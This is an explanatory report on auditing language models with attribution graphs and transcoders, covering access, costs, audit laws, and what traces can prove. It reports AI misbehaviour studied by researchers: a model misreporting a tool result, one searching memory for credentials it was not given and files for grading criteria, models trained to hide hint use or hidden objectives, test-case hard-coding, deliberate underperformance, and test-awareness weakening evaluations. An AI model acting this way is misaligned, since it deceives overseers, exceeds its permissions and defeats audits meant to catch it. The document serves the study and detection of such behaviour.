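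Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 from the question and −5 from features for a familiar name. Its pre-activation is −2, so its activation and all its outgoing edges are 0. Without the familiar name, its pre-activation would be 3 and it would switch on. Even if the surrogate represents this correctly, the graph will leave the feature out, because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt and most of them are irrelevant. The omission doesn't lower the completeness score, because it doesn't count as an error.

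Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one mentioning a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, and the other an unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin". They examined every feature that was active on at least one of the two prompts. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they are candidates to add to the graph for Jordan. The graph can then show which features suppress them.

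Comparing a pair of prompts works only if researchers already suspect what the model might have done instead. A pair that varies the name won't reveal a feature that depends on the date or on who is asking. Needing a hypothesis also removes one of the main attractions of attribution graphs, that researchers can explore a computation without first guessing what they will find.

Differences in which features are active on two prompts can also be misleading, because transcoders often split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. When a feature is active on only one of two prompts, a similar feature may therefore play the same role on the other.

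Another suggested way to find suppressed features is to ablate active features and see which inactive ones switch on. This needs no contrasting prompt, but it could miss features with more than one suppressor. If two features each contributed −5 in the example, removing either one would leave the pre-activation at −2, and the "can't answer" feature would stay off. A contrasting prompt with an unfamiliar name would remove both contributions, and the feature would switch on.

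### Warning signs in a graph

These failures are hard to detect from average scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, compares transcoders by their average replacement and completeness scores over 100 prompts. If 99 prompts scored 0.8 and one scored 0.1, the average would still be 0.793.

A reader can check the errors along the path that supports a particular claim. For each feature on the path, they can add up the absolute values of the incoming edges and calculate what share comes from error nodes. If a refusal feature receives 0.4 from other features and 1.6 from error nodes, 80% of its input is unexplained, even if the whole graph scores well. In a pruned graph, the calculation should also include the inputs that pruning removed.

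Attention probably carries the decision if the graph runs straight from a token in the prompt to the same token in the output, with no node that depends on the question. A reader can check this by changing the part of the prompt that should decide the answer, such as by swapping 1945 and 1776 in the World War II question. If the answer changes from B to A and the new graph looks the same apart from the letter, neither graph contains the reason for the choice. Even recent graphs may not explain attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, still freezes attention patterns when it builds its graphs.

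A prompt that looks unlike ordinary text, such as the scrambled request, is a sign that the trace may miss the computation, and the reader can notice it before drawing the graph. The reader can also compare the transcoder's reconstruction error on each token with its usual error, and repeat the trace with normal spelling. The graph for the normal spelling may be much easier to read, but the model could be refusing the scrambled version for a different reason, such as the scrambling itself.

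## What an outside auditor can see and run

Every method described so far reads or changes values inside the model. Developers of the most capable models usually let outsiders only send text and receive text back, so the methods an auditor can run depend on what further access the developer agrees or is required to give.

### The access each method needs

| Task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
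| Multiply out weights between units | The weights |
| Trace a prompt with frozen gradients | The weights, or a service that returns activations and gradients |
| Draw an attribution graph | The same, plus a transcoder for every MLP layer |
| Train a transcoder | Activations from the model on a billion or more tokens |
| Test a trace by intervening | The ability to change activations during a run |

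A closed model's public interface returns text and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which is not enough to trace the model's circuits. An auditor could train an open model to imitate the closed one and trace the imitation, but two models that give the same answers may compute them differently.

The auditor doesn't always need a copy of the weights. A developer could run the auditor's code on its own servers and return only the results. Hanna and colleagues plan to connect *circuit-tracer* to the National Deep Inference Facility, which lets researchers work with hosted models remotely. This arrangement protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the server ran the right model.

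Training a transcoder requires the most access. Ameisen and colleagues save activations from every layer to disk and load them during training. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, storing each MLP layer's input and output at two bytes per number takes about 240 kilobytes per token, or 240 terabytes for a billion tokens. An auditor can avoid the storage by recomputing activations as needed, but must then have access to the model throughout training.

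A transcoder's accuracy also depends on the text it is trained on. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data. An outsider would rarely have the fine-tuning data. A transcoder trained only on public text would probably be least accurate on behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, such as refusals, and audits often examine this kind of behaviour.

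### What it costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models, in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip running at half its maximum speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, these runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. That is cheap for an audit, but each figure covers only one successful training run, not failed attempts or the work of interpreting the features.

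Training compute rises 18-fold for a model about 3.5 times as large because the larger transcoder has more features, trains on more tokens, and needs more and longer decoder vectors for each feature. Even the smaller transcoder, for Gemma 2 2B, has about 67 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model itself. Each of its two million features has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to, and each vector contains 2,304 numbers.

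The compute needed for a commercial model is harder to estimate. The Haiku transcoder had six times as many features as the one in the 9B estimate and was trained on just over five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, training would take about 32 times as much compute, or 123,000 H100 hours. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so the real figure could be quite different. The Haiku transcoder still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

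Per-layer transcoders need fewer parameters per feature than cross-layer ones. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports training them for Gemma 3 4B, with 40,960 features per layer, in about seven hours per layer on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. At that rate, all 34 layers take about 240 hours. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders do at least as well for the same training compute, but that finding rests partly on measures such as the replacement score, which favours short paths. Cross-layer transcoders showed no comparable advantage in their perturbation tests, so an auditor who cares mainly about mechanistic faithfulness has little reason to prefer them.

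Another option may take even less compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only some of the original neurons active in Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map per layer to correct the MLP output. The pruned model alone predicted the original's MLP outputs and next-token probabilities badly. Adding the maps brought its KL divergence from the original model below that of transcoders, although its reconstruction error remained much higher. The result held in other models too. Each map has about 6.6 million parameters, and the units in the trace are the model's own neurons. But a low KL divergence only shows that the outputs agree, so the auditor would have to test the connections separately.

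Once a transcoder exists, tracing a short prompt takes little compute. The software runs one backward pass for each active feature, so a 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token needs about 4,700 passes. A 10,000-token conversation would need 2.35 million passes at the same rate, and a full table of the edges between those features would have about 5.5 trillion entries. *circuit-tracer* lets users limit the number of features they trace from, which makes long inputs manageable but could leave out something important. This is a serious limitation for audits of AI agents, whose transcripts are often long.

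### Models that anyone can trace

For some open models, an auditor doesn't need to train transcoders because other people have published them. Hanna and colleagues listed the first three rows below in late 2025, and the Gemma 3 transcoders come from Gemma Scope 2.

| Model family | Sizes | Public transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
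| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer with skip connections, and some cross-layer |

*circuit-tracer* runs on a single graphics card, with at least 15 gigabytes of memory recommended for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. It loads the transcoders' decoders from disk only when needed, so memory use stays close to that of the model alone. By default it supports common model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A slower, experimental mode works with any language model on Hugging Face if someone has trained transcoders for it. Auditors can trace Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B on the Neuronpedia website without writing code, and can also run Gemma 2 2B in a free Google Colab notebook.

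These tools also let users intervene on a model's features. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of Gemma 2 2B's "Texas" features by −4 and set its "California" features to 10 times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. These settings are strong, so the result calls for the same caution as in earlier experiments, but anyone can repeat this one with different values.

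If a company deploys one of these models unchanged, an auditor can therefore trace it and test the trace without the company's help. For a closed model, the auditor depends on a law or a contract for access.

### What audit rules say about access

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), this was the only US AI law that required third-party audits as of July 2026.

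Auditors under the Act get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their task. The Act defines model weights and mentions them in its rules on cybersecurity, but its audit clause does not mention weights, activations or gradients. An auditor who wanted to trace a circuit would have to argue that doing so was reasonably necessary to check compliance with the framework. That argument would be strongest if the framework relied on interpretability, for example if the developer had promised in it to examine a model's internals before release. If the framework relied only on behavioural tests, the developer could reasonably object.

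The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor could still run traces on the developer's computers, but might not be able to take away the activations, or even the graphs, for someone else to check. The developer may redact parts of the published report, and the state's freedom-of-information law does not cover the auditor's working papers. The report must describe the audit's methodology, so readers should at least learn whether the auditor examined the model's internals, unless the developer redacts that part.

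California has two laws on AI auditors, but neither gives them access to a model that its developer wants to keep closed. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must list the metrics and methods they propose to use, which could include circuit tracing. The law does not require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, and it has no clause on access to models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (MLex, 2026).

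The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the single-page document on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company commits to working with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company and its evaluator presumably have to negotiate technical access.

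European law is more explicit about access to the model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover gradients and activations, although it doesn't name them. Only the Commission has this power, so an auditor working for a customer or an insurer couldn't use it.

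### When the developer supplies the surrogate

An auditor with limited time and access may have to use a transcoder that the developer trained. The developer has the data, the hardware and often the only working surrogate, but it also has an interest in the audit's result.

The developer could get a favourable trace without falsifying anything. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders trained from different random starting points share few features, so a developer that trained ten could choose the one with the cleanest graphs, perhaps sincerely believing it was the best. It could also leave a type of prompt out of the training data without realising that this mattered, and the computation on those prompts would then end up in error nodes. The feature labels may also be biased, because the developer's staff may have written them with a particular explanation in mind.

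These problems can exist even when outputs match, so auditors need to check a supplied transcoder against the model itself. They can measure its reconstruction error on their own prompts, including some the developer has not seen, and test important edges by intervening in the original model. They can also trace the same prompts with frozen gradients, which don't use the developer's transcoder. If the transcoder trace and the gradient trace point to different mechanisms, at least one is incomplete or wrong.

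An auditor who receives only finished graphs can do none of this. The graphs are the developer's account of its own model, so the auditor's approval adds little assurance.

### When the surrogate comes from another version

A transcoder describes the model whose activations it was trained on. Customers may use a version that has since been fine-tuned further, updated, or *quantised*, meaning that its weights were rounded to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

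*Believe it or Not* (Singhal and Kumar, ICML workshop, 2026) tests how much an auditor can learn from an outdated surrogate. Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The fine-tuned model scored 98% with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned a hint in its written reasoning. They then took cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which had been trained on the original model, ran them on the fine-tuned one, and looked for places where the reconstruction had got worse.

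The outdated transcoders did detect a change. The new errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, and two features were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model but never in the original. However, the hint-specific part of the change was only about a tenth of the total. The transcoders couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format, so an auditor would have learned that fine-tuning had altered the model but not that it had taught the model to cheat.

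Singhal and Kumar also found that reconstruction changed in almost the same pattern whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. They say this proves that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever their content. That conclusion seems too strong, because if most of the change has nothing to do with hints, the two patterns would correlate strongly however the model treated the hints.

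In an attribution graph, some of the mismatch would appear as larger error nodes, so a reader could see that more of the computation was unexplained. In the earlier example, the transcoder reconstructed an MLP output of 5 as 4.2, leaving an error of 0.8, or 16% of the output. If fine-tuning raised the output to 7 and the transcoder still gave 4.2, the error would be 2.8, or 40% of the output.

A mismatch between a transcoder and a fine-tuned model does not always produce an error. Suppose a layer in the original model computes 2s, where s is a signal from the question, and the fine-tuned layer computes s + h, where h is a signal from a hint. When s and h are both 1, both layers output 2. A transcoder that learned the original rule has no error on this prompt, but its graph attributes the whole output to the question. Setting h to 0 in the fine-tuned model would reveal the mistake, because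 the layer's output would fall to 1 while the transcoder still predicted 2.

Quantisation usually changes a model less than fine-tuning does, but even a small change can switch a feature on or off if its input is near the threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 and rounding lowers the input from 1.52 to 1.49, the feature switches off and disappears from the graph. An auditor with access to both the original and quantised models can measure how common this is by running the transcoder on the same text in each model and comparing the active features and reconstruction errors.

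*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* offers an alternative to training a new transcoder from scratch when fine-tuning has changed a model substantially. It keeps the base model's MLP layers, adds a sparse transcoder to each, and trains the transcoders so that the combined network reproduces the fine-tuned model. The added features describe what fine-tuning changed. Training penalises differences between the two networks' outputs and intermediate states. It also feeds states from one network through the remaining layers of the other and penalises any difference this makes to the final prediction, which encourages the two networks to use interchangeable states.

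This approach suits an audit of what changed between two versions. However, it doesn't explain the base model's MLP computation, and the auditor needs internal access to both versions to train the adapters. Frozen gradients avoid the problem of an outdated surrogate because they come directly from whichever version the auditor runs.

The auditor still has to confirm that the traced copy is the version customers use. The developer could provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and show that its servers load a file with the same fingerprint. Without that evidence, the auditor can send the same prompts to the traced copy and to the public service. Consistent differences would suggest that the two are not the same model, but matching answers would not rule out a small change in the weights. Even a confirmed match can soon be out of date. Illinois requires an audit only once a year,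 and its Act leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

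## Which audit claims a surrogate trace can support

Even with access to the right model and a surrogate that fits it, an auditor can't support every claim with a trace. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the attribution graph for one rejected applicant shows a nationality feature promoting "reject". One experiment can show whether that feature pushed the model towards rejecting this applicant. But if another applicant's graph has no nationality feature, the auditor can't conclude that the model ignores nationality.

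The table sorts claims by what they say about the model and gives the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | What the trace contributes | Test on the original model | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This unit affects this output on this prompt | A candidate unit and a predicted effect | Change the unit by an amount chosen in advance, and compare with random units | No effect, the opposite effect, or a similar effect from random units |
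| The model takes a certain intermediate step | A guess at where the step happens and what depends on it | Change the intermediate value and check its later effects | The result survives without the step, or a rival explanation predicts the same effects |
| A mechanism holds across a class of inputs | A hypothesis drawn from a few prompts | Repeat the test on new prompts drawn at random from the class | Too many failures, or a sample that doesn't represent the class |
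| A mechanism is absent | Places to look | Check that the same search finds planted examples of the mechanism | A single real example, or a search that misses the planted ones |
| A pattern in the trace predicts failure | Measurements for a classifier | Score the classifier on new cases like those met in use | Poor results on new tasks, or a simpler predictor that does as well |

### Effects on one prompt

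Traces are most useful for claims about one unit's effect on one output, because an auditor can test these directly. The graph narrows thousands of active features down to a few candidates and predicts how changing them will affect the output. The auditor then makes the change in the original model. If the output moves as predicted, the experiment supports the claim even if the rest of the graph is wrong.

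Without an ablation experiment, the graph is only a guess, and its quality depends on the model. *DifFRACT* ablated features in three image generators and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for FLUX.1 schnell, 0.64 for FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium. An auditor therefore can't use one model's score to show that another model's graphs are accurate.

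Developers have begun to use attribution graphs to investigate single incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one such incident from a test, in which a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to mislead.

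The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One read 492 from the tool's result. The other, which determined the answer, used an "ends in 91" feature that had become active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the false report probably came from the model's earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

The graph is reasonable evidence about where 491 came from, although the published account describes no intervention to test it. One could test it directly by removing the "ends in 91" feature at the question and checking whether the model then reports 492. The conclusion about intent is harder to support because it requires showing that something was absent, and the graph may omit relevant influences.

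Anthropic also found that features for deception were active on the tokens after "491". An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, described the model as about to complete a deceptive response. Anthropic interprets the episode as the model first copying its earlier answer and then recognising the discrepancy. That is plausible, but an outside auditor could report it only as a hypothesis about one episode.

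Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, mostly uses sparse-autoencoder features and steering to study the model's internals. It sometimes uses gradients to estimate how much a feature affected the output. It does not list attribution graphs among its main methods.

An auditor has to test the direction of a feature's effect, because neither the feature's label nor the fact that it is active shows whether it encourages or inhibits an action. In one session that Anthropic studied, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model searched far less, often because it refused outright. They found that features of this kind encouraged such actions in some contexts and inhibited them in others, possibly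 by making the model more cautious.

A positive edge in the graph could still be accurate for small changes here, because steering is a large change. An auditor should therefore test several steering strengths and report all the results.

### Intermediate steps

A claim about an intermediate step is harder to support, because changing a unit can affect the output even if that unit isn't part of the supposed process. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* addresses this by defining what would count as evidence before presenting experiments. It tests whether the Qwen-3 models plan ahead when completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant".

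The definition has two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of the planned word that causes it to produce that word later than the next token. Second, the same representation must cause the model to choose earlier words that fit the planned word, in this case "an" instead of "a". Showing that a future word can be predicted from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable without needing to plan.

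The attribution graphs suggested that features for "accountant" feed features for saying "an". To test this on many prompts, the researchers selected features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt, and either promote the planned word directly or have that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The researchers switched these features off on prompts that a model got right, and multiplied their activations by five on prompts that it got wrong.

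Switching the features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them made the models much better at it. Switching random features off sometimes did harm too, but amplifying random features didn't help. The improvement is stronger evidence than the damage that the original features help the models choose "an", because almost any large change to a model can damage its performance.

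These results could also have arisen if the "accountant" feature raised the score for "an" directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all the other features constant. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the original effect had therefore passed through other features, as the graphs had suggested.

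The same kind of test would work for the bank's model. Suppose the auditor claims that the model infers an applicant's nationality from the name and then uses it to reject the application. If so, changing the nationality feature should alter the decision even when the name stays the same, and changing the name should make little difference when the auditor holds the feature constant. If changing the name makes a large difference, the name also affects the decision by another route, and the claim is at best incomplete.

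### A class of inputs

Claims based on the planning experiments can also easily become too broad. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", which is more common than "an" and probably the models' default, so it would have been wrong to say of most sentences that the model plans its choice of article. Even the larger Qwen-3 models rarely planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets, so a general claim that they plan ahead would have been false for most of the poems.

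To support a claim about a class of inputs, the auditor has to define the class, draw new prompts from it at random and repeat the test. Suppose the auditor predicts that switching off the nationality feature will lower the score for "reject". The auditor defines the class as all of last year's applications on which the feature was active and draws 200 of them at random. The prediction holds for all 200.

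If the prediction fails for a share p of the population, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 draws is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the prediction fails for less than about 1.5% of that population. A single failure in the sample would raise the limit to about 2.4%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995 successes in a row.

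This calculation assumes the draws are independent. If the 200 prompts were ten rewordings each of 20 applications, and all the versions of an application gave the same result, the sample would effectively contain only 20 cases, and the limit would be about 14%. The auditor also can't include the prompts that suggested the hypothesis, because those were chosen for fitting it.

The 1.5% limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so it does not cover next year's applications, applications in another language or applications written to manipulate the model. It is also a weak guarantee against rare triggers. If a hidden behaviour appears on one application in 100,000, a random sample of 200 has only a 0.2% chance of including such an application.

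Test prompts may also differ from real ones in ways the model can detect. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. However, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo considered the results little evidence either way. According to Anthropic, Apollo gave no formal assessment. Drawing prompts from real use reduces this problem.

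The 200 successes support the prediction about switching off the feature, but they don't support every edge in the graph that led to that prediction. Testing whether the same graph appears each time would require computing a new graph for every prompt. In *DifFRACT*, a graph for FLUX.1 dev took 46 minutes on average, so 200 of them would take about 153 hours on one chip.

### What verification can certify

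For some small networks, researchers can replace sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that are guaranteed to agree with the whole network for every input in a region. A typical region contains all the images that differ from a given one by no more than a small amount. If f_G is the network, f_C is the circuit with all other units held at constant values, and Z is the region, the guarantee is

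‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a *verifier*, software that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

They compared this with the usual approach, which checks agreement only on sampled inputs. Each percentage is the share of circuits that stayed within the accepted difference throughout the region, and the times are averages per circuit.

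| Dataset | Found by sampling | Time | Found with proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

Most of the circuits that passed on sampled inputs therefore failed for some nearby input. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits found by setting the units outside them to zero or to their averages. When those units could take any values reachable within the region, only 33% to 63% of the circuits stayed within the accepted difference.

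These guarantees are far from achievable for a commercial language model. The networks came from the verification field's standard benchmarks, and the proven circuits in the table averaged between 7 and 30 neurons or image filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Text also poses a separate problem, because a small change to a sentence has no definition as natural as the one for images, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same.

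A certificate would also leave part of an auditor's question open, because it covers the circuit's output and not its mechanism. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six units using XOR. Most of the units cancel, so the output always equals x₂. One unit computes x₂ directly. Another computes x₁ and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂, so combining these two with XOR also gives x₂. A circuit with only the first unit matches the network on every input, and so does a circuit with only the other two. Even perfect certificates for both circuits would not show which is "the" mechanism.

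The method also certifies parts of the original network. To certify a trace through a transcoder, researchers would need a further proof that the transcoder responds to interventions the same way as the layer it replaces.

### Predicting failures

A trace can also be useful even if no one knows whether it describes the mechanism correctly. If graphs for wrong answers tend to look different from graphs for right ones, an auditor can use the difference as a warning sign. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They made a graph for each step in the model's written reasoning, measured properties such as the number of active features and the density of connections, and trained a classifier to predict which steps were wrong.

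The metric is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test task | Best simpler method | Graph classifier, same task | Graph classifier, trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 45.8% or 61.6% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 55.1% or 69.6% |
| School maths problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 44.4% or 57.0% |

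The graphs contained information that the simpler methods missed, but much of it did not carry over from one task to another. A classifier trained on Boolean logic did worse than guessing on school maths problems. Training on all three tasks together restored nearly all the performance on arithmetic and school maths, but not on Boolean logic. An auditor would therefore need labelled failures from the kind of task the model is used for.

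AUROC can also make a predictor look more useful than it is when failures are rare. In the Boolean task, only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of them, the classifier had to flag 79% of the correct steps. Out of 100,000 steps, it would flag 190 of the 200 wrong ones and about 79,000 correct ones, so about one flagged step in 417 would be wrong, compared with one in 500 of all steps. On arithmetic, the classifier flagged 37% of the correct steps at the same setting, which is better but still a lot of false alarms.

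Zhao and colleagues describe far too little evidence to support their claim that they established a causal role for the patterns in errors. In one problem, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Switching off a single multiplication feature made it add first and reach the right answer. In another problem, they corrected a mistake by amplifying a feature. These experiments show that two features mattered in two problems, but not that the overall properties the classifier uses, such as the density of the graph, cause errors. Zhao and colleagues themselves call this part of the work exploratory.

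Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use traces to predict when a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. They trace a few informative words in each sentence and turn the results into a graph of the whole argument. They compare this graph with a second one built from the model's internal states as it processes the same sentences, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

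Shen and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier detectors on four datasets. However, the labels come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning. A high score therefore shows that the method agrees with those signs. An auditor could use the method to choose which transcripts to examine, but not to prove that a particular explanation is false.

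### Hidden behaviours and claims of absence

Auditors most want to be able to say that a model has no hidden objective. Trials with planted behaviours give some idea of how often an audit would miss one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials with human teams. In one, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

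Human trials are hard to repeat, because the participants know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

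With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings for a text, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format. A similar tool, which had the audited model write the user's messages, reached 53.2%. Neither tool requires access to the audited model's internals.

Tools that used the internals helped with only some models. The easiest targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone. Misleading results sometimes distracted the agent from questions that would have worked.

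Sparse autoencoders, the closest of these tools to circuit tracing, helped little overall. On models with a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the text-based tools raised them to 15 in 16. In another case, the planted behaviour was to hard-code the answers to the test cases when a problem was impossible, and to present this as a complete solution. The agent saw features that pointed to competitive programming but didn't work out the behaviour.

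None of the tools in this trial traced circuits, so the trial doesn't show whether tracing would have helped. Tracing may not help much with finding a hidden behaviour, because a graph explains a particular output, and the auditor first needs a prompt on which the behaviour appears. It is probably more useful once the behaviour has been found, as with the misreported tool result, which Anthropic first noticed through automated tests of behaviour.

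These success rates also show how little a clean result proves. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. The audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour is there is

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would leave the chance at 8%. Real hidden behaviours may be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they planted theirs by narrow training, which may make the models easier to audit than ones where the behaviour emerges more diffusely.

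An auditor who wants to claim that a mechanism is absent should measure how often the search finds mechanisms that are present. One way is to plant a similar behaviour in a copy of the model and have someone who doesn't know what it is run the same search. If they don't find it, finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence of absence. If they do, finding nothing supports a limited claim about behaviours like the planted one, provided that what the graphs leave out, such as suppressed features and changes in attention, affects both searches equally.

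### How much weight safety assurance can give to traces

Internal evidence can add to safety assurance even though it can't prove that a model is safe. Behavioural tests have weaknesses, especially if a model can tell that it is being tested, and a method that examines activations will probably fail in different cases. Such a method can also be useful without a complete account of the mechanism. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scanned transcripts for unusually high activity in features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. Staff then reviewed the most concerning groups of transcripts. In one group, the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. Such monitoring is worthwhile even if it misses many problems, since reviewers can confirm each one it finds by reading the transcript.

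Ruling out hidden behaviour, by contrast, requires knowing how often the method fails. Nobody can measure this directly for a frontier model's real hidden behaviours, and trials with planted ones suggest that internal tools become less useful as models get better at concealment. Anthropic also warns that, without further progress, its current alignment methods as a whole, including interpretability, could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned actions in much more advanced systems.

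Both arguments seem right, and together they imply that a confirmed sign of danger should count for more than a trace that shows none. If a trace suggests a dangerous mechanism and an experiment on the original model confirms it, that is strong evidence whatever the surrogate's average accuracy. Traces that show nothing alarming should lower an auditor's concern only slightly. A regulator could reasonably require developers to investigate suspicious behaviour with traces, but should not accept clean traces as the main reason to approve a model.

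### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can judge a claim based on a trace only if they know how the auditor reached it. The following list is inferred from the evidence above and is not taken from an existing standard. A report should state:

- the exact claim and the population of inputs it covers
- which version of the model the auditor traced, which version customers use, who trained the surrogate, and how well it reconstructs the traced version on the audit's own prompts
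- what the surrogate held constant, and how much of the input to the features behind the claim came from error nodes or pruned nodes
- every intervention the auditor tried, with its strength and layer range, including the ones that failed, and which settings the auditor chose before seeing results
- the effect of the same interventions on random features, and any rival explanations that the auditor tested
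- how the auditor selected the prompts, how many there were, and how many contradicted the prediction
- for a claim of absence, how often the same search found planted examples
- for a warning sign, how common failures are, how many false alarms it produces, and how well a simpler method does
- who labelled the features, and whether another auditor can rerun the analysis

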